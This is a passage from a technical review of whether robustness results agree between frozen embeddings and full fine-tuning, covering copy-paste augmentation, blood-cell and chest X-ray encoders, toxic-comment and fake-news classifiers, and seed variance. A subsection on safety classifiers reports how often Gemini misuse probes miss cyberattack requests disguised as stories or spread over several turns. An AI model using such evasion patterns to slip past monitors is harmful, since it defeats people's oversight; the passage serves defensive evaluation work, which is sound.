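An effect can hold in both setups in direction, order or size. The direction holds if the method helps in both, the order holds if the methods rank the same way, and the size holds if the difference between setups, D, is close to zero. Direction and order are independent. For example, three methods with effects of +3, +2 and +1 on frozen embeddings and −1, −2 and −3 under fine-tuning would keep their order, but every effect would change sign.

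On STRANGE-Bench the direction of the effect is clear, since the smallest gain in atypical F1 was 17.9 points. The ranking of the methods in the table is less certain. Every frozen result comes from one run, as do the fine-tuned results for ordinary training and Simple Copy-Paste. The researchers repeated both fine-tuned versions of XPaste with four seeds, and the average gaps were −0.6 without AAS and −0.8 with it. That 0.2-point difference is no larger than the variation between seeds, and a more negative gap does not mean more equal treatment. The two versions differ more clearly on scenes whose objects never appear together in COCO, with four-seed averages of 95.1 and 96.1.

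AAS also differed somewhat between the two setups. On frozen embeddings, it selected the objects to paste throughout training. Under fine-tuning, it was used only in the last five of ten epochs, together with 7,805 extra generated scenes, and the researchers then averaged the resulting weights with those of the ordinary XPaste model. The comparison between Simple Copy-Paste and XPaste is therefore cleaner, and XPaste is well ahead on atypical scenes in both setups.

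Whether the size of the effect held depends on the measure. XPaste reduced the gap between typical and atypical F1 by 15.8 points on frozen embeddings and 22.9 under fine-tuning, so D is +7.1. It raised atypical F1, the score under shift, by 27.7 and 26.9 points, so D is −0.8. The results differ because XPaste also raised typical F1, by 11.9 points on frozen embeddings and 4.1 under fine-tuning, so the gap narrowed less on frozen embeddings. XPaste closed 46% of the distance between atypical F1 and a perfect score on frozen embeddings, and 83% under fine-tuning.

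Gairola and colleagues suggest that a gap remains in the frozen setup because DINOv3's features have built-in associations between objects, which a linear head cannot separate. This is plausible, since the best frozen atypical score is only 68.1. But the gap alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because pasting improved atypical scores by about the same number of points in both setups.

In the coverage study, effect sizes can be compared across the two setups only for the per-group thresholds. For ERM with a ResNet-50, these thresholds raised worst-group coverage on Waterbirds by 30.6 points with frozen embeddings and 29.7 with fine-tuning. On CelebA the gains were 5.9 and 7.7 points. Group DRO's effect on worst-group accuracy varied much more between setups. Its gains were 14.4 points frozen and 22.2 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, but 34.1 and 7.4 on CelebA. These gains aren't directly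 comparable, because the frozen version changed only the head and the fine-tuned version kept only the encoder. The CelebA figures are still consistent with the finding of Izmailov and colleagues that most of group DRO's benefit on that dataset lies in the last layer.

Even the direction of the pasting effects is less certain on real photographs. On COCO images with frozen embeddings, Simple Copy-Paste narrowed the gap between typical and atypical F1 from 8.6 to 5.7 points, but only because typical F1 fell by 3.9 points and atypical F1 by 1.0. Under fine-tuning, it raised atypical F1 by 0.8 points. On Objects365, another photo collection, XPaste narrowed the gap by 2.7 points with frozen embeddings and widened it by 0.4 under fine-tuning. The smaller of these changes could easily be due to chance.

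XPaste's gain in atypical F1 was also much smaller on real photos, falling from about 27 points on STRANGE-Bench to between one and two on COCO and none on Objects365. Some of its pasted objects came from a smaller version of the image generator that produced STRANGE-Bench, so part of the large gain may come from exposure to generated images in training. Such exposure can't explain all of it, because Simple Copy-Paste uses only real objects and still gained 18 to 20 points on the generated scenes. But both setups used the same test scenes, so their agreement can't rule out a partial effect.

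## Medical images: when the ranking depends on the classifier placed on the embeddings

An experiment with a frozen encoder measures the encoder and the head together, so a poor result can come from either. Two medical studies from 2026 help separate their effects. One tried eight kinds of head on the same blood-cell embeddings, and the other fitted one kind of head to different parts of the encoders' output for chest X-rays.

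### Fifteen encoders and four sources of blood-cell images

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested fifteen frozen encoders on sorting white blood cells into five types. They trained every classifier head on Acevedo, a dataset of 10,298 images from one scanner model, then tested it without further training on Matek, MLL23 and Raabin, three datasets made with other equipment. The score is macro-F1, the average of the five classes' F1 scores.

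With logistic regression, the encoders scored between 0.980 and 0.997 on held-out Acevedo images and between 0.386 and 0.704 on MLL23. (Sharma and Tapadiva call MLL23 the largest shift, although scores on Raabin were lower.) DinoBloom-L, which was pretrained on blood cells, ranked first on Acevedo but tenth on MLL23.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well one ranking predicts another. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties,

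ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of encoders and d is the difference between an encoder's two ranks. Here is the calculation for five of the fifteen:

| Encoder | Acevedo score | Rank | MLL23 score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | 0.997 | 1 | 0.552 | 4 | 9 |
| RedDino | 0.994 | 2 | 0.704 | 1 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 0.993 | 3 | 0.571 | 3 | 0 |
| DINOv2-S | 0.988 | 4 | 0.634 | 2 | 4 |
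| ResNet-50 | 0.980 | 5 | 0.416 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. For all fifteen encoders it is 0.27.

### The order under eight heads

Sharma and Tapadiva repeated this with other heads, each time comparing how the encoders ranked on Acevedo and on a target under the same head. One was a linear SVM, another linear classifier, which is trained to separate classes by a wide margin. The nearest-average heads assign an image to the class whose average embedding is closest, and the nearest-neighbor head assigns it the label of the closest training image.

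| Head | Acevedo macro-F1 | ρ, Matek | ρ, MLL23 | ρ, Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, very strong penalty | 0.967 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.991 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression, moderate penalty | 0.990 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression, weak penalty | 0.989 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Linear SVM | 0.990 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
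| Nearest average, by distance | 0.890 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Nearest average, by angle | 0.892 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.943 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

On MLL23, the first five heads have correlations of 0.13 to 0.38, while nearest neighbor reaches 0.77. Nearest neighbor averages 0.64 over the three targets, but on Raabin, logistic regression with a moderate or weak penalty does better.

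The nearest-average heads also draw flat boundaries between classes, yet they reach 0.61 and 0.69 on MLL23, so linearity alone does not explain the problem. Logistic regression and the SVM may do worse because they are fitted to separate the training classes as well as possible, which can make their boundaries depend on details specific to one scanner.

Near-ceiling accuracy on Acevedo probably also contributes. The linear heads' source rankings depend on accuracy differences of about 0.001, which is only three images in a held-out set of about 3,090. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only fifteen encoders. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.28 to 0.69 for ρ = 0.27 and 0.43 to 0.92 for ρ = 0.77. The better evidence for nearest neighbor is that it beat logistic regression in ten of the twelve pairings when each dataset in turn served as the source.

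However, a higher rank correlation did not lead to better choices of encoder. With logistic regression, the encoder with the best Acevedo score matched the best encoder on Matek but scored 15.1 points below it on MLL23 and 6.4 points below it on Raabin. With nearest neighbor, the gaps on the same three datasets were 0, 8.8 and 12.9 points. The average gap was about 7 points for both classifiers.

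The ranking also depends on input size. In the main comparison, which used images 224 pixels wide, RedDino led on MLL23. At 518 pixels, on a smaller set of images, DinoBloom-S scored 0.698 and RedDino 0.646.

Rankings sometimes hold when the head changes. *GENEB* (2026) compares logistic regression with a small neural network on frozen embeddings from 11 genomic models, across 13 tasks, and reports highly stable rankings. That comparison changed the head but kept the task the same, which is a milder test than checking whether rankings hold when the scanner changes.

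### Effective robustness when source scores are nearly equal

Effective robustness is little help here, because the line that predicts OOD scores from ID scores is unreliable when the ID scores are so similar. A straight line fitted to the fifteen pairs of Acevedo and MLL23 scores has a slope of about 7.6, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 16. An encoder that scores 0.01 higher on Acevedo could therefore have a predicted MLL23 score anywhere from 0.01 lower to 0.16 higher. If the line were flat, every encoder would have the same predicted score, and effective robustness would rank them in the same order as OOD score.

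Researchers usually rescale the scores, which spreads out values near 1 but also magnifies their noise. A classifier head with 99.7% accuracy makes about nine errors on the held-out Acevedo images.

When models are trained on different data, it is also unclear which test set counts as in-distribution (ID). *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes contradictory conclusions about the same models, depending on whether the ID test set came from ImageNet or from YFCC, another image collection. It proposes controlling for accuracy on both test sets.

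### Prior exposure to the test source

DinoBloom's pretraining included all three target datasets but not Acevedo, so its target scores do not measure performance on unfamiliar scanners, even if the classification head was not trained on any target data.

To see how much exposure could matter, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned DINOv2-S, a general encoder with no blood-cell pretraining, on labeled Matek images. They then froze it again and trained a new head on Acevedo. The score on Matek rose by 0.281, from 0.497 to 0.778. On MLL23, which the encoder had not seen, it rose by 0.148, from 0.614 to 0.761. The gain was 0.133 larger on Matek, the exposed dataset. The Acevedo score barely changed, so the source results would not have revealed the exposure.

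Over half of the Matek gain also appeared on MLL23, presumably because fine-tuning taught the encoder to distinguish cell types in general. The extra gain also depends on which datasets are compared. When the experiment was repeated with each target, fine-tuning on Matek raised the Raabin score by 0.325, about as much as fine-tuning on Raabin itself (0.321). Because the encoder learned from labels, the experiment can't show how much DinoBloom gained from pretraining without labels. Exposure evidently did not guarantee success, since DinoBloom-L placed tenth on MLL23.

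Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test of pretraining itself in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. One training set contained only natural images, and another included 13 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. The two models scored about the same on natural test images (39.7% and 39.0%), but on renditions the model trained only on natural images scored 17.8% and the other scored 40.8%. Training without renditions also lowered effective robustness to them.

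This affects how to read the CLIP results of Kumar and colleagues, in which the frozen setup beat fine-tuning by 18.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. It seems very likely that CLIP's original training data contained many renditions. If so, part of that lead may exist because fine-tuning on photographs weakened something the encoder had already learned about such images. That would still be an advantage of freezing, but not evidence that frozen embeddings handle unfamiliar kinds of image.

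### Small lesions in chest X-rays

Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied five frozen vision transformers in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*. These networks divide an image into a grid of patches and produce a vector for each patch and a summary vector for the whole image. Researchers usually fit the linear head to the summary vector.

The study used 3,543 X-rays, each 1,024 pixels square, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around lesions. The researchers trained linear heads to distinguish boxes containing a lesion from random regions of the same size in X-rays without that kind of lesion. The heads used either the summary vector, the average of all patch vectors, or the average of only the patches that overlap the box. The table gives the median lesion size and the AUC averaged over the five encoders, with the range in brackets.

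| Lesion | Median size (pixels) | Share of image | Summary vector | All patches | Patches in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 28 × 28 | 0.07% | 0.75 (0.66–0.81) | 0.76 (0.70–0.81) | 0.93 (0.90–0.98) |
| Nodule | 45 × 45 | 0.19% | 0.76 (0.69–0.84) | 0.78 (0.74–0.84) | 0.93 (0.90–0.96) |
| Mass | 147 × 147 | 2.1% | 0.73 (0.56–0.86) | 0.74 (0.68–0.82) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) |

All three columns come from the same frozen encoders, so the patch vectors still contain much of the information that the summary vector lacks. The last column is a generous estimate, though, because the head is given the location to examine, which a working system would not have. The head may also score higher by identifying the part of the chest, since radiologists' boxes cluster where lesions occur and random regions do not.

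The evidence that small size causes the loss is mixed. Masses cover about thirty times the area of calcifications, yet the summary vector does no better on masses. Among lesions of the same type, however, heads that classified whole images did worse on the smaller ones in 14 of 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type. The average drop in those 14 was 0.12. The largest gap was for nodules with RAD-DINO, an encoder pretrained on X-rays, which scored 0.611 on small nodules and 0.854 on large ones. The comparison for masses is weak because the test set has only 31 of them.

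### The fine-tuned comparison and the frozen control

Muthyala and colleagues also altered small areas of ordinary X-rays and trained heads to detect the alterations. On one large dataset, heads on the five summary vectors scored between 0.500 and 0.604 for circles, lines and squares up to 8 pixels wide, where 0.5 is chance. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored between 0.972 and 0.992.

That comparison shows that the alterations are detectable in the pixels. It does not show that fine-tuning made the difference, because the ResNet-50 also differed from the encoders in architecture and pretraining, and from most of them in input size. The comparison also does not show whether fine-tuning the transformers would recover the signal.

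To control for architecture, the researchers froze a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels. It scored 0.500 on blurred squares 4 and 8 pixels wide, the same as the transformers, so using a convolutional network is not enough by itself to raise the score. But this ResNet and the fine-tuned one also differ in pretraining and input size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same five transformers would test that effect directly.

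Heads on the altered patches scored almost 1.0 in this experiment, which is hard to believe. BiomedCLIP, one of the five encoders, takes images 224 pixels wide, so a 4-pixel blur shrinks to less than one pixel. Its patch head still scored 0.998, while a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on a small window around the blur scored 0.685. The head may have detected some other difference between the patches from clean and altered images. A later control gave more believable results by making the alterations at each encoder's own input size. In that control, neither kind of head could detect a 4-pixel alteration. For 16- and 32-pixel alterations, the patch heads scored 0.692 to 0.994 and the summary heads 0.505 to 0.895.

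### Telling missing information from an unsuitable head

Averaging over patches can hide a local signal without removing it from the encoder. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) show that if a change affects M of N patches, the average of all patches moves by only M/N of the affected patches' average movement. With 4 of 729 patches, that is 0.5%. Such a small movement would be easy to detect if nothing else varied, but irrelevant objects elsewhere in the image also move the average.

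The test used a small colored shape among 10 to 50 distractors. With the encoder frozen, the head had to name the shape and color correctly both in an image and in an edited copy with a different answer, which guessing achieves 2.8% of the time. Heads on whole-image vectors scored at most 3.5%. A head that learned which patches to weight, without being told where the shape was, reached 93.5%, and one given the location reached 99.3%. On real photographs, where the question was the color of one of two similar objects, the corresponding scores were 4.3%, 17.0% and 33.0%, so learning which patches to weight helped much less.

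The blood-cell embeddings also contain more information about cell type than the Acevedo heads could use. Sharma and Tapadiva trained linear heads on a balanced sample from all four datasets, and these heads identified the cell type with 89.1% accuracy on average over 11 encoders. Even if they classified every Acevedo image correctly, their accuracy on the other three datasets would average about 85%. Heads trained only on Acevedo averaged a macro-F1 of 0.47 on those three datasets.

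A robustness method that fails on frozen embeddings may therefore have failed for lack of information or because of the head. Three checks, in order of cost, help to distinguish these:

1. Fit the same kind of head with labeled examples from the shifted source. If it does well, the embeddings contain the information, and the method did not find it from the original training data.
2. If that head fails, fit one that can weight individual patches. Success would mean that the pooling hid the signal.
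3. If both fail, fine-tune the same encoder on the same data. An improvement at this stage is much better evidence that the frozen features lacked something.

*Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.605 for the best linear head on a frozen encoder and 0.840 after fine-tuning the same encoder. It concludes that a linear classifier on frozen features cannot recover much of the signal. But the heads on the frozen encoder used features averaged over the whole feature map, so a head with access to local features might have closed part of the gap.

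## Text classifiers: last-layer correction, fine-tuning and unequal comparisons

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared head-only refitting with full fine-tuning for toxic-comment classifiers, using the same encoders and data for both. Two other studies of text classifiers made unequal comparisons, because one also changed the features and the other changed the training data.

### DFR with and without a frozen encoder

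The UNMASK pipeline finds spurious patterns in text without human group labels. A language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether a comment contains religious words. The pipeline uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict the label. The language model then edits each of these patterns out of real examples to check whether the classifier's predictions change.

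On CivilComments, the pipeline kept ten patterns. Each one divides the training comments into four groups, according to whether the pattern is present and whether the comment is toxic. The researchers drew the same number of comments from each of a pattern's groups, then pooled the samples for all ten patterns. They used this balanced data in two ways:

- DFR refits only the head of a model that ERM has already fine-tuned on the task.
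- DFR-FT updates the whole model, including the encoder. The paper lists no learning rate or number of epochs for it.

The frozen embeddings therefore come from an encoder already trained on the task, so the comparison shows only whether the encoder should also adapt to the balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. The 16 groups are the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. RoBERTa is the same kind of model as BERT, with more extensive pretraining.

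| Encoder | ERM | DFR | DFR-FT | DFR minus DFR-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.97 ± 1.32 | 70.67 ± 2.79 | 65.57 ± 0.47 | 5.10 |
| RoBERTa | 55.66 ± 0.67 | 72.12 ± 0.26 | 71.78 ± 1.71 | 0.34 |

Balanced data helped in both setups on both encoders. On BERT, the robustness effect was 11.7 points frozen and 6.6 fine-tuned, so D is −5.1. On RoBERTa, the effect was 16.5 points frozen and 16.1 fine-tuned, so D is −0.3.

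The RoBERTa gap is only a fifth of DFR-FT's standard deviation, so there is no sign of a difference. On BERT the gap is almost twice the larger standard deviation, but three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and a 95% interval that allows for this extends from about −2 to 12 points. Freezing probably did help on BERT, but this experiment cannot establish that. If both methods started from the same three ERM models, subtracting their scores seed by seed might give a more precise estimate, but the paper reports only averages.

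Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated the comparison without one of the ten patterns, which had failed a stricter test on BERT, and found gaps of 4.8 and 0.3 points. This is reassuring but not independent evidence, because the repeat used the same data and seeds.

The choice of groups mattered at least as much as the setup. DFR on BERT averaged 64.8% with groups based on the single words most associated with each label, compared with 71.8% with groups based on the nine patterns. That difference is also uncertain, because the single-word version had a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

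### The same methods on sentence pairs

The order reversed on MultiNLI. The groups here combine the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | DFR | DFR-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.07 ± 4.14 | 37.93 ± 8.05 | 68.58 ± 2.89 |
| RoBERTa | 71.26 ± 5.01 | 70.88 ± 3.51 | 73.95 ± 3.32 |

On BERT, refitting the head lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points, while updating the whole model raised it by 6.5. The hardest group has only 87 test examples, but sampling noise can't explain a 30-point difference.

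Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a frozen head is too limited for this task because the spurious patterns are spread across all three labels. They argue that in CivilComments, the patterns are mostly mentions of identities that correlate with the toxic label, and that the encoder already separates the two classes well.

Earlier results make it doubtful that freezing caused the collapse. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted BERT's head on MultiNLI using only training data, worst-group accuracy rose by more than five points, so a head refitted on frozen embeddings can do better than ERM on this task. They balanced their data over the same groups they scored, whereas UNMASK balanced its data over several patterns at once, including word overlap and sentence length. The way UNMASK built or fitted its balanced data is therefore a more likely cause.

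When the researchers followed the original DFR recipe more closely, with its L1 penalty, BERT's overall accuracy on MultiNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% with the three seeds, while RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. They switched to an L2 penalty because of this instability. The L1 results also show how much BERT's accuracy can depend on the details of fitting the head, even when the encoder is frozen.

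### Word counts against DistilBERT

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, September 2026) audits a popular collection of real and fake news. All its real articles come from one news agency, and its fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore score well by recognizing the agency's style. A model that sees only each article's subject label gets every test article right.

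After removing the subject labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles, Verma compared a linear classifier with a fully fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. To test the main shift, a change in topic, Verma trained both models mostly on political news and tested them on other subjects, such as world news. In a second test, Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones.

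The main measure was average precision, which is high when a model ranks fake articles above real ones. Random ranking gives a score equal to the share of articles that are fake. The table also reports the AUC, and all figures are percentages.

| Test | Share of fakes | Average precision: linear | Average precision: DistilBERT | AUC: linear | AUC: DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1 | 99.95 | 100.00 | 99.95 | 100.00 |
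| New topics | 11.9 | 94.75 | 87.11 | 98.72 | 96.54 |
| Later articles | 11.3 | 99.64 | 99.99 | 99.93 | 100.00 |

DistilBERT did slightly better than the linear model on the random split and on later articles. On new topics, its average precision fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the linear model. Across five seeds, DistilBERT averaged 86.1% on new topics, and its best seed, at 92.3%, was still below the linear model.

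Average precision depends on the share of fakes, although Verma treats it as unaffected. When fakes are rarer, each real article ranked too high lowers precision more, so part of each model's loss in average precision comes from the change in class proportions. AUC does not depend on class proportions, and it fell by 3.5 points for DistilBERT and 1.2 for the linear model. DistilBERT still loses more, but both losses are much smaller than in average precision.

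The linear model uses weighted counts of words and word pairs, with up to 50,000 features and no pretrained encoder, so this comparison does not test frozen embeddings. The model's better result on new topics could come from the features, the classifier or the absence of fine-tuning. A frozen DistilBERT with a linear head would help separate these causes, but the study does not include one.

The choice of linear classifier also made a large difference. The table reports a passive-aggressive classifier, which updates its weights whenever an example falls too close to the boundary or on the wrong side. Logistic regression on the same word counts lost 9.7 points of average precision on new topics.

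The two models also received different text. Verma removed everything except letters and apostrophes for the linear model but left punctuation and digits in DistilBERT's input. Verma argues that this difference favors DistilBERT and so cannot explain its larger loss. But punctuation and number formats are also part of a publisher's style, so they could have helped DistilBERT on familiar topics by strengthening the shortcut that failed on new ones.

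DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995, but the validation data came from the same topics as the training data and did not reveal the failure. On new topics its F1 was 0.26, because it labeled about 77% of the real articles as fake, compared with about 5% for the linear model. The best possible threshold would have raised DistilBERT's F1 to 0.80, so much of the failure came from a badly placed threshold. Finding the best threshold would require labels from the new topics.

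### A GPT-2 comparison with different training data

An older study shows how a comparison can go wrong even when both setups use the same encoder. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset as positive or negative. The dataset has a large part, with labels based on the emoticons that the tweets originally contained, and a small part of 359 tweets labeled by hand.

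The paper's main comparison reports 86.3% accuracy for a linear head on frozen GPT-2 and 84.1% for a fine-tuned GPT-2. But the head was trained on 300 hand-labeled tweets and tested on the other 59, while the fine-tuned model was trained on 20,000 emoticon-labeled tweets and tested on all 359 hand-labeled ones, so only the fine-tuned model's test involved a distribution shift.

The appendix contains the two missing combinations. The table gives accuracy on hand-labeled tweets in percent, with standard errors.

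| Training data | Linear head, frozen GPT-2 | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Frozen minus fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoticon labels | 78.7 ± 0.75 | 84.1 ± 0.49 | −5.4 |
| Hand labels | 86.3 ± 0.55 | 83.7 ± 0.81 | +2.6 |

Fine-tuning beat the classifier head on frozen embeddings by 5.4 points when both models were trained on emoticon labels, the comparison that tests robustness to the shift. The frozen-embedding model did better only when both were trained on 300 tweets from the target source. In that case the fine-tuned model probably overfitted, since it reached 99.9% training accuracy.

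The headline gap of 2.2 points mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the setup, and it can be split in two ways:

86.3 − 84.1 = (86.3 − 78.7) + (78.7 − 84.1) = 7.6 − 5.4

86.3 − 84.1 = (86.3 − 83.7) + (83.7 − 84.1) = 2.6 − 0.4

In the first line, better data raises the head's accuracy by 7.6 points, and freezing lowers accuracy by 5.4. In the second, freezing raises accuracy by 2.6 points, and the change of data lowers the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 0.4. Both lines are arithmetically correct, but they give the setup effect opposite signs, so the headline numbers alone can't show whether freezing helped. The paper supports its comparison with a p-value of 0.007, but that test checks only whether the two sets of accuracies have the same distribution. A small p-value is no evidence that the setup caused the difference.

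Vargas and colleagues also ran a fairer test of whether fine-tuning had harmed the encoder. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on emoticon labels, then discarded the head and fitted a new one to hand-labeled tweets. The new head reached 84.7%, compared with 86.3% for the same kind of head on the original encoder. The difference is about 1.2 standard errors, so fine-tuning did not clearly damage the features, but there is no sign that it improved them.

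### What to hold equal

A comparison of the two setups should hold five things equal:

- **Training data.** Both setups need the same examples, labels and text cleaning.
- **Encoder.** Both should start from the same pretrained weights and receive inputs of the same length. If the frozen features are task-trained, fine-tuning should start from that same task-trained network.
- **Tuning budget.** This means an equal chance to find good settings, not identical settings. The GPT-2 heads used a learning rate 1,000 times the fine-tuning rate, which is reasonable, but trying only one rate per setup could have handicapped either.
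- **Model selection.** The same rule and validation data should decide when to stop and which run to keep. Labels from the shifted source would give one setup a large advantage if the other selected its models without them.
- **Test set.** Both setups need the same test examples, and enough of them. With 59 tweets, one error changes accuracy by 1.7 points.

The three studies met these conditions to very different degrees:

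| Condition | UNMASK, DFR and DFR-FT | Fake-news audit | GPT-2, main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Same balanced groups | Same articles, different cleaning | Different tweets and labels |
| Encoder | Same | Word counts against DistilBERT | Same |
| Tuning budget | Unclear, since DFR-FT's settings are not listed | No search over settings for either | One learning rate each |
| Model selection | Unclear for DFR-FT | Same validation measure | Validation set only for fine-tuning |
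| Test set | Same | Same | 59 against 359 tweets |

Of the three comparisons, only UNMASK's mostly isolates the effect of the setup, but with so few seeds, its main gap isn't clear on either encoder. Fitting the missing heads in the other two would have taken little time. For GPT-2, training a head on hand-labeled tweets took under four seconds per epoch.

### Safety classifiers

AI companies use similar classifiers to detect misuse of their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes Google's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes are small classifiers that take the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as input. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

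The hardest shift for simple probes was from short prompts to very long ones. A linear probe that averages over all the words missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. A more complex probe, which takes the highest score from any short stretch of text, missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts, even though it was not trained on long prompts. The activations evidently contained the signal, but averaging diluted it, much as it did with small lesions in chest X-rays.

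Other shifts stayed difficult. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, this probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the same requests, missed 21%. In conversations that turned malicious over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Gemini missed 14%. Gemini also raised more false alarms on harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues conclude that distribution shift remains a problem for both kinds of classifier. They prompted the language models rather than fine-tuning them, so the study gives no estimate of D.

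A company may also update its language model, which changes the embeddings, but keep the safety classifier trained on the old ones. In March 2026, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated this by adding noise to test embeddings of online comments. At a noise level of 0.02, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. Its confidence was above 80% on about 72% of its errors, so average confidence would have been a poor way to detect the failure.

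The paper describes this noise as a turn of about one degree, but its formula implies about 31 degrees. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of the 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, while each embedding has length 1. Another version of the simulation adds the same vector to every embedding. That should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave the AUC almost unchanged, but the paper reports a collapse there too, so the code may not match the formula.

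The simulation used one seed and no real model update, and the researchers list the size of real changes as unknown, so it can't show how often an update would break a classifier. Testing the old head on labeled examples after each update would measure this directly, and refitting the head if it fails takes little compute.

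## What a single random seed can show

The *UNMASK* comparison used three seeds and still could not show whether freezing BERT's encoder helped, and many published results come from only one seed. The conclusions a single-seed result can support depend partly on what the seed changes, which differs between frozen embeddings and full fine-tuning.

### What the seed changes

In full fine-tuning, the seed determines the head's starting weights and the order of the data, and usually also any random cropping or flipping of images and which parts of the network dropout switches off.

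A linear head on frozen embeddings may also start from random weights and see the examples in a random order, but neither has to affect the result. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty λ|v|², for example, has only one best head, so the seed has no effect once the solver converges. If two different heads, a and b, both had the lowest possible total loss, the head halfway between them would have a logistic loss no higher than the average of theirs, because the logistic loss is convex. Its penalty would be lower than the average of theirs by λ|a − b|²/4, so it would have a lower total loss than either, which is a contradiction.

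In Octadion and colleagues' frozen-embedding experiments, ERM and AFR had zero spread across five seeds, so four of the five runs added no information. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) similarly found that the accuracy of a regularized linear model on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation below 0.01 points between runs.

Even with a frozen encoder, results under distribution shift can depend on the seed. Suppose the only training embedding is (1, 0), and a head without a penalty starts from random weights (a, b). Gradient descent adjusts a to fit the example but never changes b, because the second entry of the embedding is zero. On a new embedding (0, 1), the head's output is b, which depends only on the seed. Heads trained from different seeds therefore give the same output on inputs like the training example but different outputs on the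 shifted one. Adding a small L2 penalty, which would shrink b to zero, or starting the head at zero would remove this dependence.

Seeds can affect frozen results in other ways. DFR draws random balanced subsets, so its head depends on the draw. A small neural network on top of the embeddings can reach many different solutions depending on the seed. If the encoder has already trained on the task, refitting the head does not vary the seed used in that earlier training.

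In long training runs, varying any one random choice produces about as much variation as varying them all. Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights, with 4,000 runs per condition. After 64 epochs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when all the random choices did. Jordan also tried multiplying a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training, with everything else unchanged. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as two networks with unrelated seeds (5.19%). In short runs, each random choice contributed only part of the variation.

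Fixing the seed can make a run repeatable, but the run may still be atypical. Sharing a seed between methods, such as ERM and group DRO, probably also does little to make a comparison fairer. It would cancel some noise if the two runs stayed similar, but changing the loss function disturbs training much more than a tiny change to one weight does.

### What a spread of zero leaves out

On satellite images, Kumar and colleagues reported OOD accuracy of 32.0 ± 3.5 for fine-tuning and 36.6 ± 0.0 for the frozen setup, with three runs of each. The frozen score is above the whole fine-tuned interval (28.5 to 35.5), so seed noise is unlikely to explain the lead.

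The ± 0.0 only means that fitting the same head to the same embeddings gives the same answer. Three other sources of error remain:

- The training sample. A different set of North American images would have produced a different head. Researchers can estimate this error by refitting the head on random resamples of the saved embeddings, which takes little compute.
- The test sample. For a head with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error on the 87 examples in the hardest MultiNLI group of *UNMASK* is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 87), or 4.9 points, even if every seed gives the same score.
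- The encoder. Both intervals describe one pretrained network, and another copy of it, pretrained with a different seed, might behave differently.

A table of frozen results with tiny error bars can therefore look much more certain than it is.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave the best-known demonstration of seed effects under distribution shift in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, for three epochs each, varying only the classification head's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

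The 100 models were almost equally accurate on new MultiNLI examples, scoring between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, a pair of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

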